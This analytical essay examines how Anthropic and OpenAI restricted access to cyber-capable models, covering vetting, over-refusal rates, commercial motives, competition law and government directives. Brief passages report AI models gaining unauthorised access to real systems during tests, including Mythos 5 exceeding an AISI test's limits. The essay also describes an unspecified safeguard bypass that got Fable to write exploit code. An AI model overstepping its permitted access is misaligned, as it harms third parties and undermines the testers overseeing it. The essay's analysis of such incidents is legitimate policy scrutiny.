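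Three things seem to have failed. A supplier's credentials gave access to more than its work required. Anthropic relied partly on outsiders not knowing where the model was. And nobody stopped the group for at least two weeks, perhaps because monitoring designed to catch cyberattacks would not flag someone building a website.

Vetting the Glasswing partners more carefully wouldn't have prevented any of this. The calculation of expected misusers includes only approved organisations, but staff and contractors at the developer and at the cloud companies that run the model can also reach it. Anthropic now requires some customers to use short-lived keys and company-controlled devices. Requiring the same of its suppliers would help against a similar failure.

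The episode also makes the estimated 5% chance of a leak look too low, because unapproved people got in on the first day. The assumed harm of 1,000 extra attacks looks far too high for this particular leak, since no one has linked it to any attack, but a criminal group with the same access could have done much more damage.

Vetting users doesn't control what a model does unasked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports a fourth. According to Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026), Anthropic found the first three after OpenAI disclosed break-ins by its own models.

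### What defenders outside the programmes can do

People who don't apply, or who fail the checks, can still use Fable. Anthropic lets them review code, look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, fix known flaws and sort through security alerts. Fable's classifiers may interrupt exploit generation, penetration testing and malware analysis.

The user gets a message when Opus 4.8 takes over a blocked security request. Opus 4.8 is less capable and has its own cyber safeguards, so it may also refuse. Blocked biology requests go to Opus 5 instead.

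This covers much of the Shrinkpic volunteers' job. They can ask Fable to read their code, find the missing check and write the patch. But they can't count on it to make the malicious picture that proves the flaw is real and shows that the patch works. An outside researcher has a bigger problem, because a maintainer who already gets too many reports is likely to leave one without a working demonstration until last.

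Some of the blocking is deliberately overcautious. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after the government's June order, it acknowledged that the safeguards block some tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous. In June the company said Fable 5 handed over to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about security, so it is weak evidence of how often security researchers were blocked.

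In Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer for cybersecurity and 40% fewer for biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If that is true, and if both models received similar requests, roughly 60% of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity blocks were unnecessary. Some of the remaining blocks may be unnecessary too, but these percentages don't show how many.

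The improvement helps people whose ordinary debugging kept getting flagged. It helps penetration testers less, because Anthropic still intends Fable to block their work. Axios reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, so switching to another company's model didn't necessarily help.

The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers with access to Daybreak Blue think its restrictions put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. In OpenAI's own August test, Blue barely raised the share of advanced requests that GPT-5.6 Sol completed, which supports their complaint.

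A defender who is refused access can use GLM-5.3 instead, if they own or can rent the hardware to run it. Vetting errors therefore matter most for work that only the newest restricted models can do. For that work, admitting a thief by mistake gives him a capability he couldn't download, and a defender refused by mistake has no good substitute.

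## Whether the restriction serves commercial exclusivity

When defenders have no good substitute for a model, whoever controls it has something valuable to sell. Anthropic and OpenAI give security reasons for restricting their strongest cyber models. The restriction could also bring them or their partners *commercial exclusivity*, an advantage in price, product or market position that depends on denying others access.

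Restricting access to the model could benefit the developer commercially in at least five ways. It could attract publicity, hide a shortage of computing capacity, support a high price for large customers, give partners an advantage over their competitors, or push buyers towards the developer's own security products. Each would produce different evidence in the public record.

### Publicity

A developer that mainly wanted publicity would announce the danger loudly when attention was most valuable and start selling the model soon afterwards. Anthropic's timing fits this pattern fairly well. In April, Fortune (2026) put the company's value at about $380 billion and noted that it was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Fortune also wrote that withholding Mythos "could pay off in the long run". Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft prospectus on 1 June, expanded Glasswing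 the next day and released Fable 5 a week later. By then it was worth $965 billion, more than OpenAI, according to the security news site teiss. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) says that Anthropic's advances in coding and cybersecurity had "enticed new business customers".

In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, the analyst Ben Thompson sympathises with cynics who regard Anthropic's warnings as scare-mongering for marketing. He points out that the model went from being too dangerous for the public to having a public version with guardrails in only two months.

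But the company's value would probably have risen a lot anyway. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, Amodei says revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos. Anthropic also didn't fully control the timing, since Fortune had revealed the model's existence in March after a data leak.

Withholding the model also cost Anthropic sales. Anthropic states in its prospectus that new models drive customers' usage and therefore revenue (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). Mythos Preview was good at general programming as well as security, but for nine weeks Anthropic couldn't sell it to most of its customers. Amodei told Chang that this had hurt the company commercially. He has an interest in saying so, but the claim follows from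 how Anthropic makes money. A sceptic can answer that the lost sales made the warning newsworthy, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the publicity was worth more than the sales.

The same commercial pressure can also end a restriction too early, which sceptics tend to overlook. Anthropic released Fable 5 only a week after saying that nobody had strong enough safeguards, and Fortune (2026) noted that the release came just over a week after the confidential filing. A company about to sell shares has reasons both to look responsible and to put its best model on sale. Anyone who distrusts the April restriction because of the share offering has the same reason to distrust the June release.

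The public version of the prospectus, filed on 26 October, does little to decide between these readings. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the prospectus presents trusted-access programmes as a way to block misuse. Anthropic also tells investors that it expects the market to reward trustworthy and secure AI, so it is open about hoping to profit from caution. Wang and Soni were struck that about 80 of the document's 261 pages concern risk, against 48 on the business. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". If he is right, the company was not using fear to sell its shares. The long list of risks is weak evidence either way, because a company selling shares is far more likely to be sued for hiding a risk than for exaggerating one.

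### Scarce computing capacity

If Anthropic had too few chips in April to serve Mythos Preview to everyone, calling the model too dangerous would have been a flattering way to justify rationing it. If that was the reason for the restriction, Anthropic would admit more users as it gained capacity, and would have no reason to treat hacking differently from other heavy uses.

A shortage of computing capacity is plausible. Amodei says Anthropic had planned for its capacity to grow tenfold in a year, or about 1.8 times per quarter. Revenue grew more than threefold in the first quarter. If capacity had grown as planned and each dollar of revenue needed as much computing as before, Anthropic would have finished the quarter with about 60% of the capacity its customers wanted. Chang mentioned reports of strained servers and of customers running out of tokens. Amodei replied that Anthropic had not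 bought too little "by any reasonable standard".

The US government raised the same concern when Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations to Glasswing in the spring, for a total of roughly 120. TNW's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the administration objected, citing security and computing capacity. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as responding that "compute is not a constraint".

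This dispute counts somewhat against the rationing explanation. If Anthropic had been using security as an excuse to keep the list short, it probably would not have tried to more than double the list and then argued with the White House about whether it had the capacity. But Anthropic may have been overconfident about its capacity, and a company about to sell shares has a reason to deny a shortage.

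The timing of the later expansion fits the rationing explanation better. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic finalised an agreement in April to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years starting in May, and made several agreements with SpaceXAI between May and October. Glasswing's expansion and Fable 5's release both came in June, and new capacity may have made them possible.

But the shortage can't explain what Anthropic has done since then. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so a million tokens should cost Anthropic about the same to produce from either. Anthropic sells Fable to anyone and lets customers use as much of it as they can pay for on ordinary programming, but still blocks exploit-writing. A company rationing chips would not single out exploits. At most, a shortage helped keep the list short in April and May.

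### A high price for large customers

A restriction can support a high price if customers with access can't get a comparable model elsewhere. If the developer were using the restriction for this purpose, we would expect it to let large customers try the model, charge them heavily once they depended on it, and charge more for the restricted version than for the public one.

The April terms were somewhat similar, offering up to $100 million in usage credits, followed by a price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Split equally among about fifty organisations, the full amount would have been about $2 million each. Such a generous free trial lets a partner's engineers build their procedures around Claude before anyone has to approve a bill.

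The $100 million in credits was also real help. Anthropic's thousand-run search of OpenBSD cost just under $20,000, so the credits would pay for about 5,000 searches of that size. But their face value overstates what Anthropic gave up, because Anthropic set the price. At November's rates, the same number of tokens would cost $32 million, and producing them presumably costs even less.

Anthropic donated $4 million in cash, with $2.5 million going to the open-source security groups Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. It also offered 25 times as much in credits usable only on its own models, which makes the package look partly like customer recruitment.

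Even successful recruitment would have brought in fairly little direct revenue. If fifty partners had each spent an extra $10 million a year, Anthropic would have gained $500 million, or about 1.4% of the $35 billion in revenue that thezvi reports for the year to September. Good relations with even one very large customer could be worth more. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

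Anthropic's current prices are the best evidence against a high-price strategy. Help Net Security confirms that Mythos 5.2 costs the same as Fable 5.2, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The faster versions of the two models also cost the same as each other, at twice those prices. Anthropic hasn't added a surcharge for fewer safeguards, though it easily could have, since penetration testers badly want a model with fewer of them.

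The 68% price fall since April is weaker evidence. It may reflect cheaper computing, or competition from OpenAI and from models that anyone can download. Mythos Preview also had no public version in April, so there was no ordinary price to compare with the partners' prices of $25 and $125.

Anthropic's pricing gives it a reason to admit more people. Most of its revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, and scanning a large codebase uses a lot of tokens. Anthropic therefore loses revenue whenever it refuses a security team, unless the team buys Fable instead.

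### An edge for partners

Restricting a model to a few companies may give them an advantage over their competitors, whether or not the developer intends it. If that advantage were the purpose, we would expect the developer to favour companies it has financial ties to and exclude those companies' main rivals.

Anthropic did choose companies it had ties to. Chang named Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among Anthropic's biggest backers, and all four were launch partners. The first three also sell access to Claude through their clouds. According to thezvi, Anthropic has committed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, also launch partners, sell security products and could improve those products with better information about flaws.

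These ties are less suspicious than they sound. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run much of the world's computing, so any serious list of important defenders would include them. They also compete with one another, as do CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and Google competes with Anthropic. A developer trying to favor one company would not have given the same model to that company's main rivals.

The companies that lost out were smaller. Suppose a customer in May asks a ten-person firm that looks for flaws in code whether it uses Mythos. The firm has to say no, while a much larger rival can say yes, and the customer may switch even if the small firm is very good at its job. The partners' terms limited them to cybersecurity work. Those terms would stop a phone maker from using Mythos to design an app, but they did little to protect the small firm, because its rival sells cybersecurity.

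Access became a selling point. Data Ingenious, the email company in Jaipur, told customers about its access to Mythos 5.2 within a day of announcing it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that security vendors were rushing to get frontier models into their products. Axios concluded that selective access let both developers keep dangerous capabilities away from attackers while finding a way to make money from them. The lobbying is good evidence that outsiders valued access. Firms still asking Anthropic for access may also have been reluctant to criticise it publicly.

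Companies outside the US had a similar grievance. TechCentral.ie's *Guillaume Princen, Anthropic* noted that Glasswing had no European company at that stage, which raised questions about how well the rest of the world could defend itself. The omission was commercially odd, since Europe was Anthropic's fastest-growing region. A company choosing partners to increase sales would have invited a few large European banks. The omission fits better with haste, or with caution about giving foreign companies a powerful hacking tool.

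The partners gained an advantage, but the evidence doesn't show that Anthropic designed the programme to give them one. The advantage was also temporary. A small firm could apply to OpenAI's trusted-access programme throughout, download GLM-5.3 from the end of August, and apply for Mythos itself from October.

### Steering buyers to the developer's own products

A company that wants Mythos to check its code but doesn't want to be vetted can buy Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's plan for large organisations, and use Claude Security. If Anthropic were using the restriction to sell Claude Security, we would expect it to make that product the easiest route to Mythos and to give competing products the model later or on worse terms.

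Claude Security began running on Mythos 5 on 21 August, 46 days before the wider verification programme opened on 6 October. During that time, an ordinary company that wanted Mythos to scan its code had a much better chance if it bought Anthropic's product. Anthropic also announced versions inside other security vendors' tools on 21 August, but these were only "coming soon".

Anthropic has a good security reason to keep people from prompting the model directly, because it leaves them much less to misuse. A thief who bought Claude Security could still use it to find flaws in stolen code, but he would have to write the exploits some other way.

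That reason justifies an interface that returns only findings and patches, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's own should come first. A vendor could build one just as narrow, and Anthropic could check it. Perhaps Anthropic finished its product sooner because its engineers already knew the model, but its partners still had to wait for permission to compete with a product already on sale.

Vendors that buy tokens from Anthropic may also find it hard to compete on price. Anthropic charges its standard token rate for Claude Security scans, with no extra fee. A customer whose scan uses $1,000 of tokens pays Anthropic $1,000, but a vendor that buys the same tokens at the same rate has to charge more than that to pay its staff. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze when a dominant supplier does it to its own customers. Vendors can avoid the problem by negotiating discounts or offering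 services that Claude Security doesn't, such as overnight response to attacks, but those whose main product is code scanning have good reason to worry.

Claude Security also leads customers to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which they can open after a scan to apply the fix. They use the models they already pay for, since the scan doesn't give them access to Mythos elsewhere. There is nothing wrong with selling two products that work well together, but each flaw Mythos finds may bring Anthropic a second sale.

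In a comment under Schneier's post, a reader named KC quotes a harsher accusation from a blogger, who asked why Anthropic reported flaws without attaching patches and thought it looked like "pressure to pay for protection". This is unfair to Anthropic's open-source work, since maintainers don't pay for the reports and the company's policy is to include a suggested patch where it can.

OpenAI also decides which security vendors get its restricted models while selling a competing product, Codex Security. Of the five ways a restriction could make money, this one deserves the most attention now, because it doesn't depend on the events of April and gets more profitable as the restricted models improve.

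### Competition law

Madhavi Singh, who studies antitrust and technology regulation at Yale, argues that Glasswing may break Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US law against trade-restraining agreements between separate companies. A company acting alone may normally choose its customers, and US courts rarely make exceptions, even for monopolists. Her argument therefore depends largely on whether the partners acted together.

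Singh sees two possible violations. First, Anthropic said that partners would share information and best practices with each other as far as they could, and Singh notes that the Department of Justice regards exchanging information as a possible violation even if nobody fixes a price. Rivals that know a great deal about each other may compete less. Second, she fears that the group's best practices could become industry standards that outsiders can't meet. This worry is reasonable, since Anthropic planned to help write recommendations for regulated industries. If a regulator came to expect hospitals' suppliers to scan their code with a model like Mythos, suppliers without access would lose business.

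The other is a *concerted refusal to deal*, in which companies agree not to supply someone. Courts treat some of these as illegal *per se*, meaning that they don't weigh the benefits against the harm. Singh gives the example of Google, which can use Mythos to secure its browser while competing browser makers can't. When attackers get similar models, the competitors' products will be easier to break into. She also mentions the small security firms that compete with CrowdStrike, and the absence of Meta, Oracle and OpenAI. She says it is unclear how anyone decided which companies ran critical infrastructure.

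The argument about sharing information is the stronger of the two. Singh says that Glasswing "clearly constitutes a concerted action", but she gives no evidence that the partners had any say in whom Anthropic left out. In April, Axios described them as handpicked by Anthropic. If Anthropic alone made the list and each partner accepted its terms, the refusal was Anthropic's own decision, and Section 1 would be a weak basis for challenging it. The Section 1 claim would be much stronger if CrowdStrike had asked Anthropic to exclude a smaller rival.

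Her browser example is also less one-sided than it seems, because Mozilla, whose browser competes with Google's, used Mythos Preview too. Rivals can discuss software flaws more safely than prices or customers. For example, two banks can tell each other about a flaw in a shared encryption library without agreeing on what to charge for a mortgage.

Singh suggests that companies describe a planned collaboration to the Department of Justice and ask for a *business review letter*, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The letter doesn't rule out a later case but makes one much less likely. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the department quickly issued such letters to medical suppliers that wanted to work together on protective equipment. For Glasswing, it could have considered how long the exclusivity should last, what partners could share, and whether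 they could use the model to improve their commercial products. An April launch might have had to go ahead before the letter arrived, but six months of restricted access left plenty of time to get one.

### Why a profitable restriction can still be justified

A restriction prevents the same number of attacks whether the company imposes it for safety or for profit. If keeping exploit-writing from criminals for five months spared a hospital an attack, the hospital is no worse off because Anthropic also won some customers. Profit can also help, since a company is more likely to keep paying for vetting and monitoring if it doesn't lose money on them.

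Profit matters because outsiders have to rely on the developer for much of what they know. Suppose that, before any announcement, you think there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous enough to restrict. Then the developer announces that it is. How much you should change your mind depends on how often the developer would make the same announcement about a harmless model:

| | Developer gains nothing by restricting | Developer profits by restricting |
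|---|---|---|
| Chance it announces danger if the model is dangerous | 90% | 95% |
| Chance it announces danger if the model is not | 10% | 60% |
| Chance the model is dangerous, given the announcement | 79% | 40% |

The percentages in the first two rows are invented, and the last row follows from them by Bayes' theorem. With a developer that profits, the calculation is

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.95}{0.30 \times 0.95 + 0.70 \times 0.60} \approx 0.40$$

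The announcement barely changes your estimate, because the developer would probably have made it even if the model were harmless. Suppose an independent laboratory also tests the model and reports that it is dangerous. If the laboratory would report this for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, your estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous rises from 40% to 86%. The developer's profit motive makes its own claim weaker evidence, so more proof is needed, and outside evidence can provide it.

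The exploit benchmarks and AISI's tests provide some evidence that Mythos Preview could write exploits. That claim therefore depends much less on Anthropic's honesty than the claim that it could turn novices into attackers.

A profit motive can also distort a restriction that was right at the start. The developer may keep it two months too long, or define dangerous work so broadly that customers need the developer's own product for tasks a public model could do safely. Evidence that the model was dangerous in April doesn't show that the restriction is still needed or that it covers the right tasks.

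### Tests for a commercial motive

Outsiders can't observe a developer's motive directly, but they can check whether a restriction is broader, longer or more expensive than security requires. A developer acting for security has little reason to object to any of these checks.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Has it published who qualifies? | Not in any detail for the April partners. Since October, yes for Defense Access and Red Team Access, but it reviews each applicant for Specialized Access individually | Yes for identity checks. For Red and GPT-6 Cyber, it also judges whether the company is suitable |
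| Can partners' competitors get in? | Large ones could in April. Small security firms had to wait, but can now apply | Companies can apply for Blue and Red. GPT-6 Cyber started with a few users, including Palo Alto Networks and Cisco |
| Have outsiders checked the danger? | AISI tested Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.2, but reportedly not Mythos 5.1 before its launch | AISI tested GPT-5.5. Independent evidence on GPT-6 Cyber is limited |
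| Is there an end date or condition? | A general promise of wider release once safeguards improved, which Fable partly fulfilled. No end condition for Mythos | No end date. It planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to all approved Red customers within weeks |
| Do approved users pay the ordinary price? | Yes for Mythos 5.2. Mythos Preview had no public version to compare | Unclear. A $1 billion programme subsidises some public bodies and essential services, which doesn't show what other approved users pay |

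Publishing criteria is the easiest test to pass, because a developer can publish fair rules and still apply them more generously to companies it favors. Anthropic and OpenAI would reveal more by publishing how many applicants they accept and refuse at each level, and how many of those refused compete with an existing partner or with the developer's own security products. A small code-scanning company that Anthropic turned away could then see whether its refusal was part of a pattern. Both companies could publish these figures without naming any applicants.

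Anthropic's outside testing has a troubling gap. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes what was reportedly the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. Anthropic gave no explanation, and British officials feared that American laboratories were becoming protectionist. TNW had not verified the report. AISI, METR and a company named Frontier Design did test the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. But Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 when it opened the programme in October, so many new applicants were asking for a model whose danger AISI had reportedly had no chance to assess in advance. If a developer can skip outside testing when it is in a hurry, that testing won't reassure anyone who already suspects its motives.

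Anthropic does best on the equal-pricing test, but a developer could charge approved users the ordinary rate and still profit from exclusivity through its own products. Claude Security and Codex Security therefore need a second test of whether competing vendors can get the same model on the same day, at a price that lets them compete. Anthropic failed the same-day access part of this test in August.

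The missing end condition is the most serious failure for both companies, because a restriction with no end can turn into an ordinary commercial advantage without anyone deciding that it should. A better condition would lift the restriction on each kind of task once people can download a model that does it about as well. This would work better than a fixed date, since nobody in April knew when attackers would catch up. The restriction on exploit-writing at the level of Mythos Preview would then have lifted at the end of August. Anthropic might reply that most criminals can't run GLM-5.3 as easily as they could use a hosted Mythos with no filters. This could justify keeping an identity check for somewhat longer, but refusing a small testing firm that had passed the check would be much harder to justify.

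## Who should decide, and to whom they answer

No rule required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview in April, and none sets when the company should stop restricting the models that followed. Anthropic has a rulebook for dangerous models, but it doesn't list hacking among the dangers.

### Anthropic's own rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, names four capabilities that call for extra precautions. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one covering known weapons and the other new ones. The others are an AI system's opportunities to sabotage an organisation that relies on it, and the ability to automate research in fields such as AI. Cyber skills are not on the list, so Anthropic could conclude in the system card for Mythos Preview that catastrophic risks remained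 low, while holding the model back largely because of those skills.

Anthropic's policy didn't require the restriction, and if the company had decided in April to sell unfiltered exploit-writing to everybody, nothing on the list would clearly have prevented it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does grade cyber capability, so OpenAI had a written standard to cite when it delayed Astra. But each company writes its own rules and can change them. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May.

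Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It must publish information about a new model sooner in two cases. The first is when it publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than those in the last report. The second is when it determines that a model used inside the company poses significant risks beyond those of its public models, in which case it has 30 days to publish.

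A forum post titled *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company probably missed the first requirement and may have missed the second. The discussion in question is Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which rated the risk of the model causing serious harm through its own actions as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic published it on 7 April, 42 days after its staff began using the model widely. Many partners had by then been using it for several weeks. (Their head start was therefore a little longer than a count from 7 April suggests.)

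The first charge depends on what "publicly deploy" means, which the policy doesn't define. One commenter replied that the phrase naturally means a release to the general public, which Anthropic had not made. Others pointed out that Anthropic's system card cites the public-deployment rule to explain why the company was discussing the risk. The commenter's reading is closer to ordinary English, but the system card makes that reading awkward for Anthropic to rely on.

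On the second charge, the 30 days begin only when Anthropic determines that a model is risky enough, and the policy sets no deadline for that determination. Anthropic could comply by delaying it, which makes the rule a bad one even if nobody broke it.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the post in public. Anthropic (2026) writes in its log of policy changes that version 3.3, of 26 May, "refines our approach to off-cycle updates" on individual models, but doesn't connect this with the criticism.

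The episode is troubling mainly because Anthropic was interpreting a rule that it wrote and that nobody else can enforce. The few weeks' delay probably hurt nobody, and Anthropic may have briefed its partners privately. Version 3.2 gave some power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose Anthropic's board. They can now ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and they must approve the reviewers. The log lists no new power over who gets a restricted model.

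### What California and the EU require

California and the EU also require disclosure, and their laws leave less room to dispute what counts as a release. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, by the time they deploy a new frontier model, a report on it. Making a model available for a third party to use counts as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A restricted release would normally count, because a partner that searches its own products for flaws is using the model for its own purposes.

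The EU's AI Act applies once a provider supplies a general-purpose model for use on the EU market, even if the model is free and has very few customers. Providers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. A model supplied only to American organisations may fall outside the Act, so developers have a small legal reason to exclude European defenders.

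Neither law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model or specifies who should get access, so a company could comply with both and still give its model only to its own investors.

Anthropic handles such duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Anthropic's system card, the framework's definition of catastrophic risk includes large-scale harms such as more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in financial damage. A large cyberattack could easily do that much damage, so the framework covers a danger that Anthropic's better-known policy doesn't list.

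### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed the postponed order, Executive Order 14409, on the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the version planned for 21 May as broader and says the delay reportedly followed calls from Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the earlier draft nearly identical, so it is unclear how much the calls changed the order.

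The order, which the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives in full, tells officials to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, then decides which models are skilled enough to be "covered frontier models". Within 60 days, officials also had to design a framework under which developers may:

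- ask whether a model they are developing is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- choose those partners together with the government.

All of this is voluntary, and by its own terms this part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that the order gives no specifics on safety testing. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nevertheless considers the classified tests and the review period significant new mechanisms.

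The order directly covers restricted releases, because the 30 days come before a developer gives the model to anyone outside, even its partners. Thirty days is about a fifth of the head start that Glasswing gave its first partners, which would be a long delay if the government began testing only when the model was otherwise ready. But Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview before any partner was, so government testers could have started then too.

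A part of the order more useful to small projects told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and decide which patches should come first. If the clearinghouse works, the Shrinkpic volunteers might receive one confirmed report instead of five overlapping ones. The order also told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. But the order creates no enforceable rights, so a rural hospital that gets no help has no legal claim under it.

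### The directive of 12 June

Ten days later the government used a compulsory power. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received an export-control directive requiring it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

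The directive left Americans free to use both models. But Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The letter gave no specific reasons. Anthropic understood that the government had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards, and later explained that researchers at Amazon had found it. The researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

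Anthropic obeyed the directive but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known. It argued that recalling a model over such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

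When Anthropic tested other models, several found the same flaws, and all of them, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If those results are right, the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the government may have known something it didn't disclose. But according to Anthropic, the government's testers at CAISI examined the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That judgment of the old safeguards is hard to reconcile with an emergency order.

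The directive didn't reach every Mythos model. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week later Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos still had Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had lost its access. The heavily filtered public model was off for everyone, yet some companies still had the April model, whose exploit-writing had started the argument. Cisco's access is defensible because Anthropic had chosen the company and could monitor it, but it is harder to see how cutting off ENISA made anyone safer.

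On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this followed two weeks of intensive negotiation. The export controls ended on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after being unavailable for 19 days.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, so the settlement inconvenienced ordinary programmers too. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department cited Anthropic's commitments in its letter of 30 June and reserved the right to bring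 the controls back if the company broke those commitments or circumstances changed. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in its headline.

### Public control without published reasons

The government may have been right, but outsiders can't tell, and that is a serious defect in a decision that took a product away from a very large number of people. Customers who lost access couldn't check whether the danger was real, and other developers couldn't learn what to avoid. In mid-June, for example, OpenAI would have struggled to predict whether its next model would be treated the same way. The government's request about GPT-5.6 soon gave it a partial answer. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concludes that US approval of frontier models has no set process.

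Officials had one good reason for secrecy, because describing a working bypass would have helped people use it. But the government could have given Anthropic its full reasons on 12 June and published them once the new classifier was in place, as in coordinated disclosure. Anthropic published its own outline of the bypass on 30 June, so by then secrecy protected very little. The Commerce Department doesn't seem to have published a comparable account of why it acted.

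Export controls were also a bad fit. They exist to keep things from foreigners, so the directive sorted users by nationality. On paper, an American thief kept the access to Fable that a Canadian nurse lost. Officials presumably used export controls because they had no law written for dangerous AI models, which is a good argument for passing one.

The government acted within three days of the launch, which counters the common objection to public control that governments are too slow for AI. It had more trouble deciding what should happen next. The voluntary framework it had announced ten days earlier did not help, because officials had not yet designed it.

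### Outside testers

A government or court that wants to judge a developer's claims needs evidence from a tester who doesn't share the developer's interests. Testers currently need the developer's consent. CAISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), and AISI also needs the developer to provide the model.

The weakness of this arrangement became visible on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, reportedly without letting AISI test it first. Citing the *Financial Times*, Kelly (2026) adds in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that similar American organisations did get access. If so, a shortage of time is a less convincing explanation, though Anthropic may have had time for only some of its usual testers.

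Four weeks before that launch, AISI had published its finding that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of an AISI test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges this. There is no public evidence that Anthropic left AISI out because of the finding. The company investigated the incident and published its analysis in October alongside an independent report, and AISI tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. But a tester that can lose its access has a reason to soften its next report, even if nobody threatens it.

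A legal right to test would remove that reason. Until one exists, developers could at least list in each system card which outside bodies tested the model, which did not, and why. In September, it would have been more informative to read which bodies had not tested the model, and why, than which had.

### Countries and small organisations without access

When Mythos 5 became available again in June, selected US organisations got it first. Four days later, Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its other partners in the US and abroad.

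Countries waiting for access to the model are often told that they will still benefit from patches made elsewhere. This is a good answer for software that everyone uses, such as Chrome, but a weaker one for software used in only one country. If Portuguese hospitals kept their records in a program that nobody else ran, American companies would have little reason to search it for flaws, while a thief with GLM-5.3 could search it at any time.

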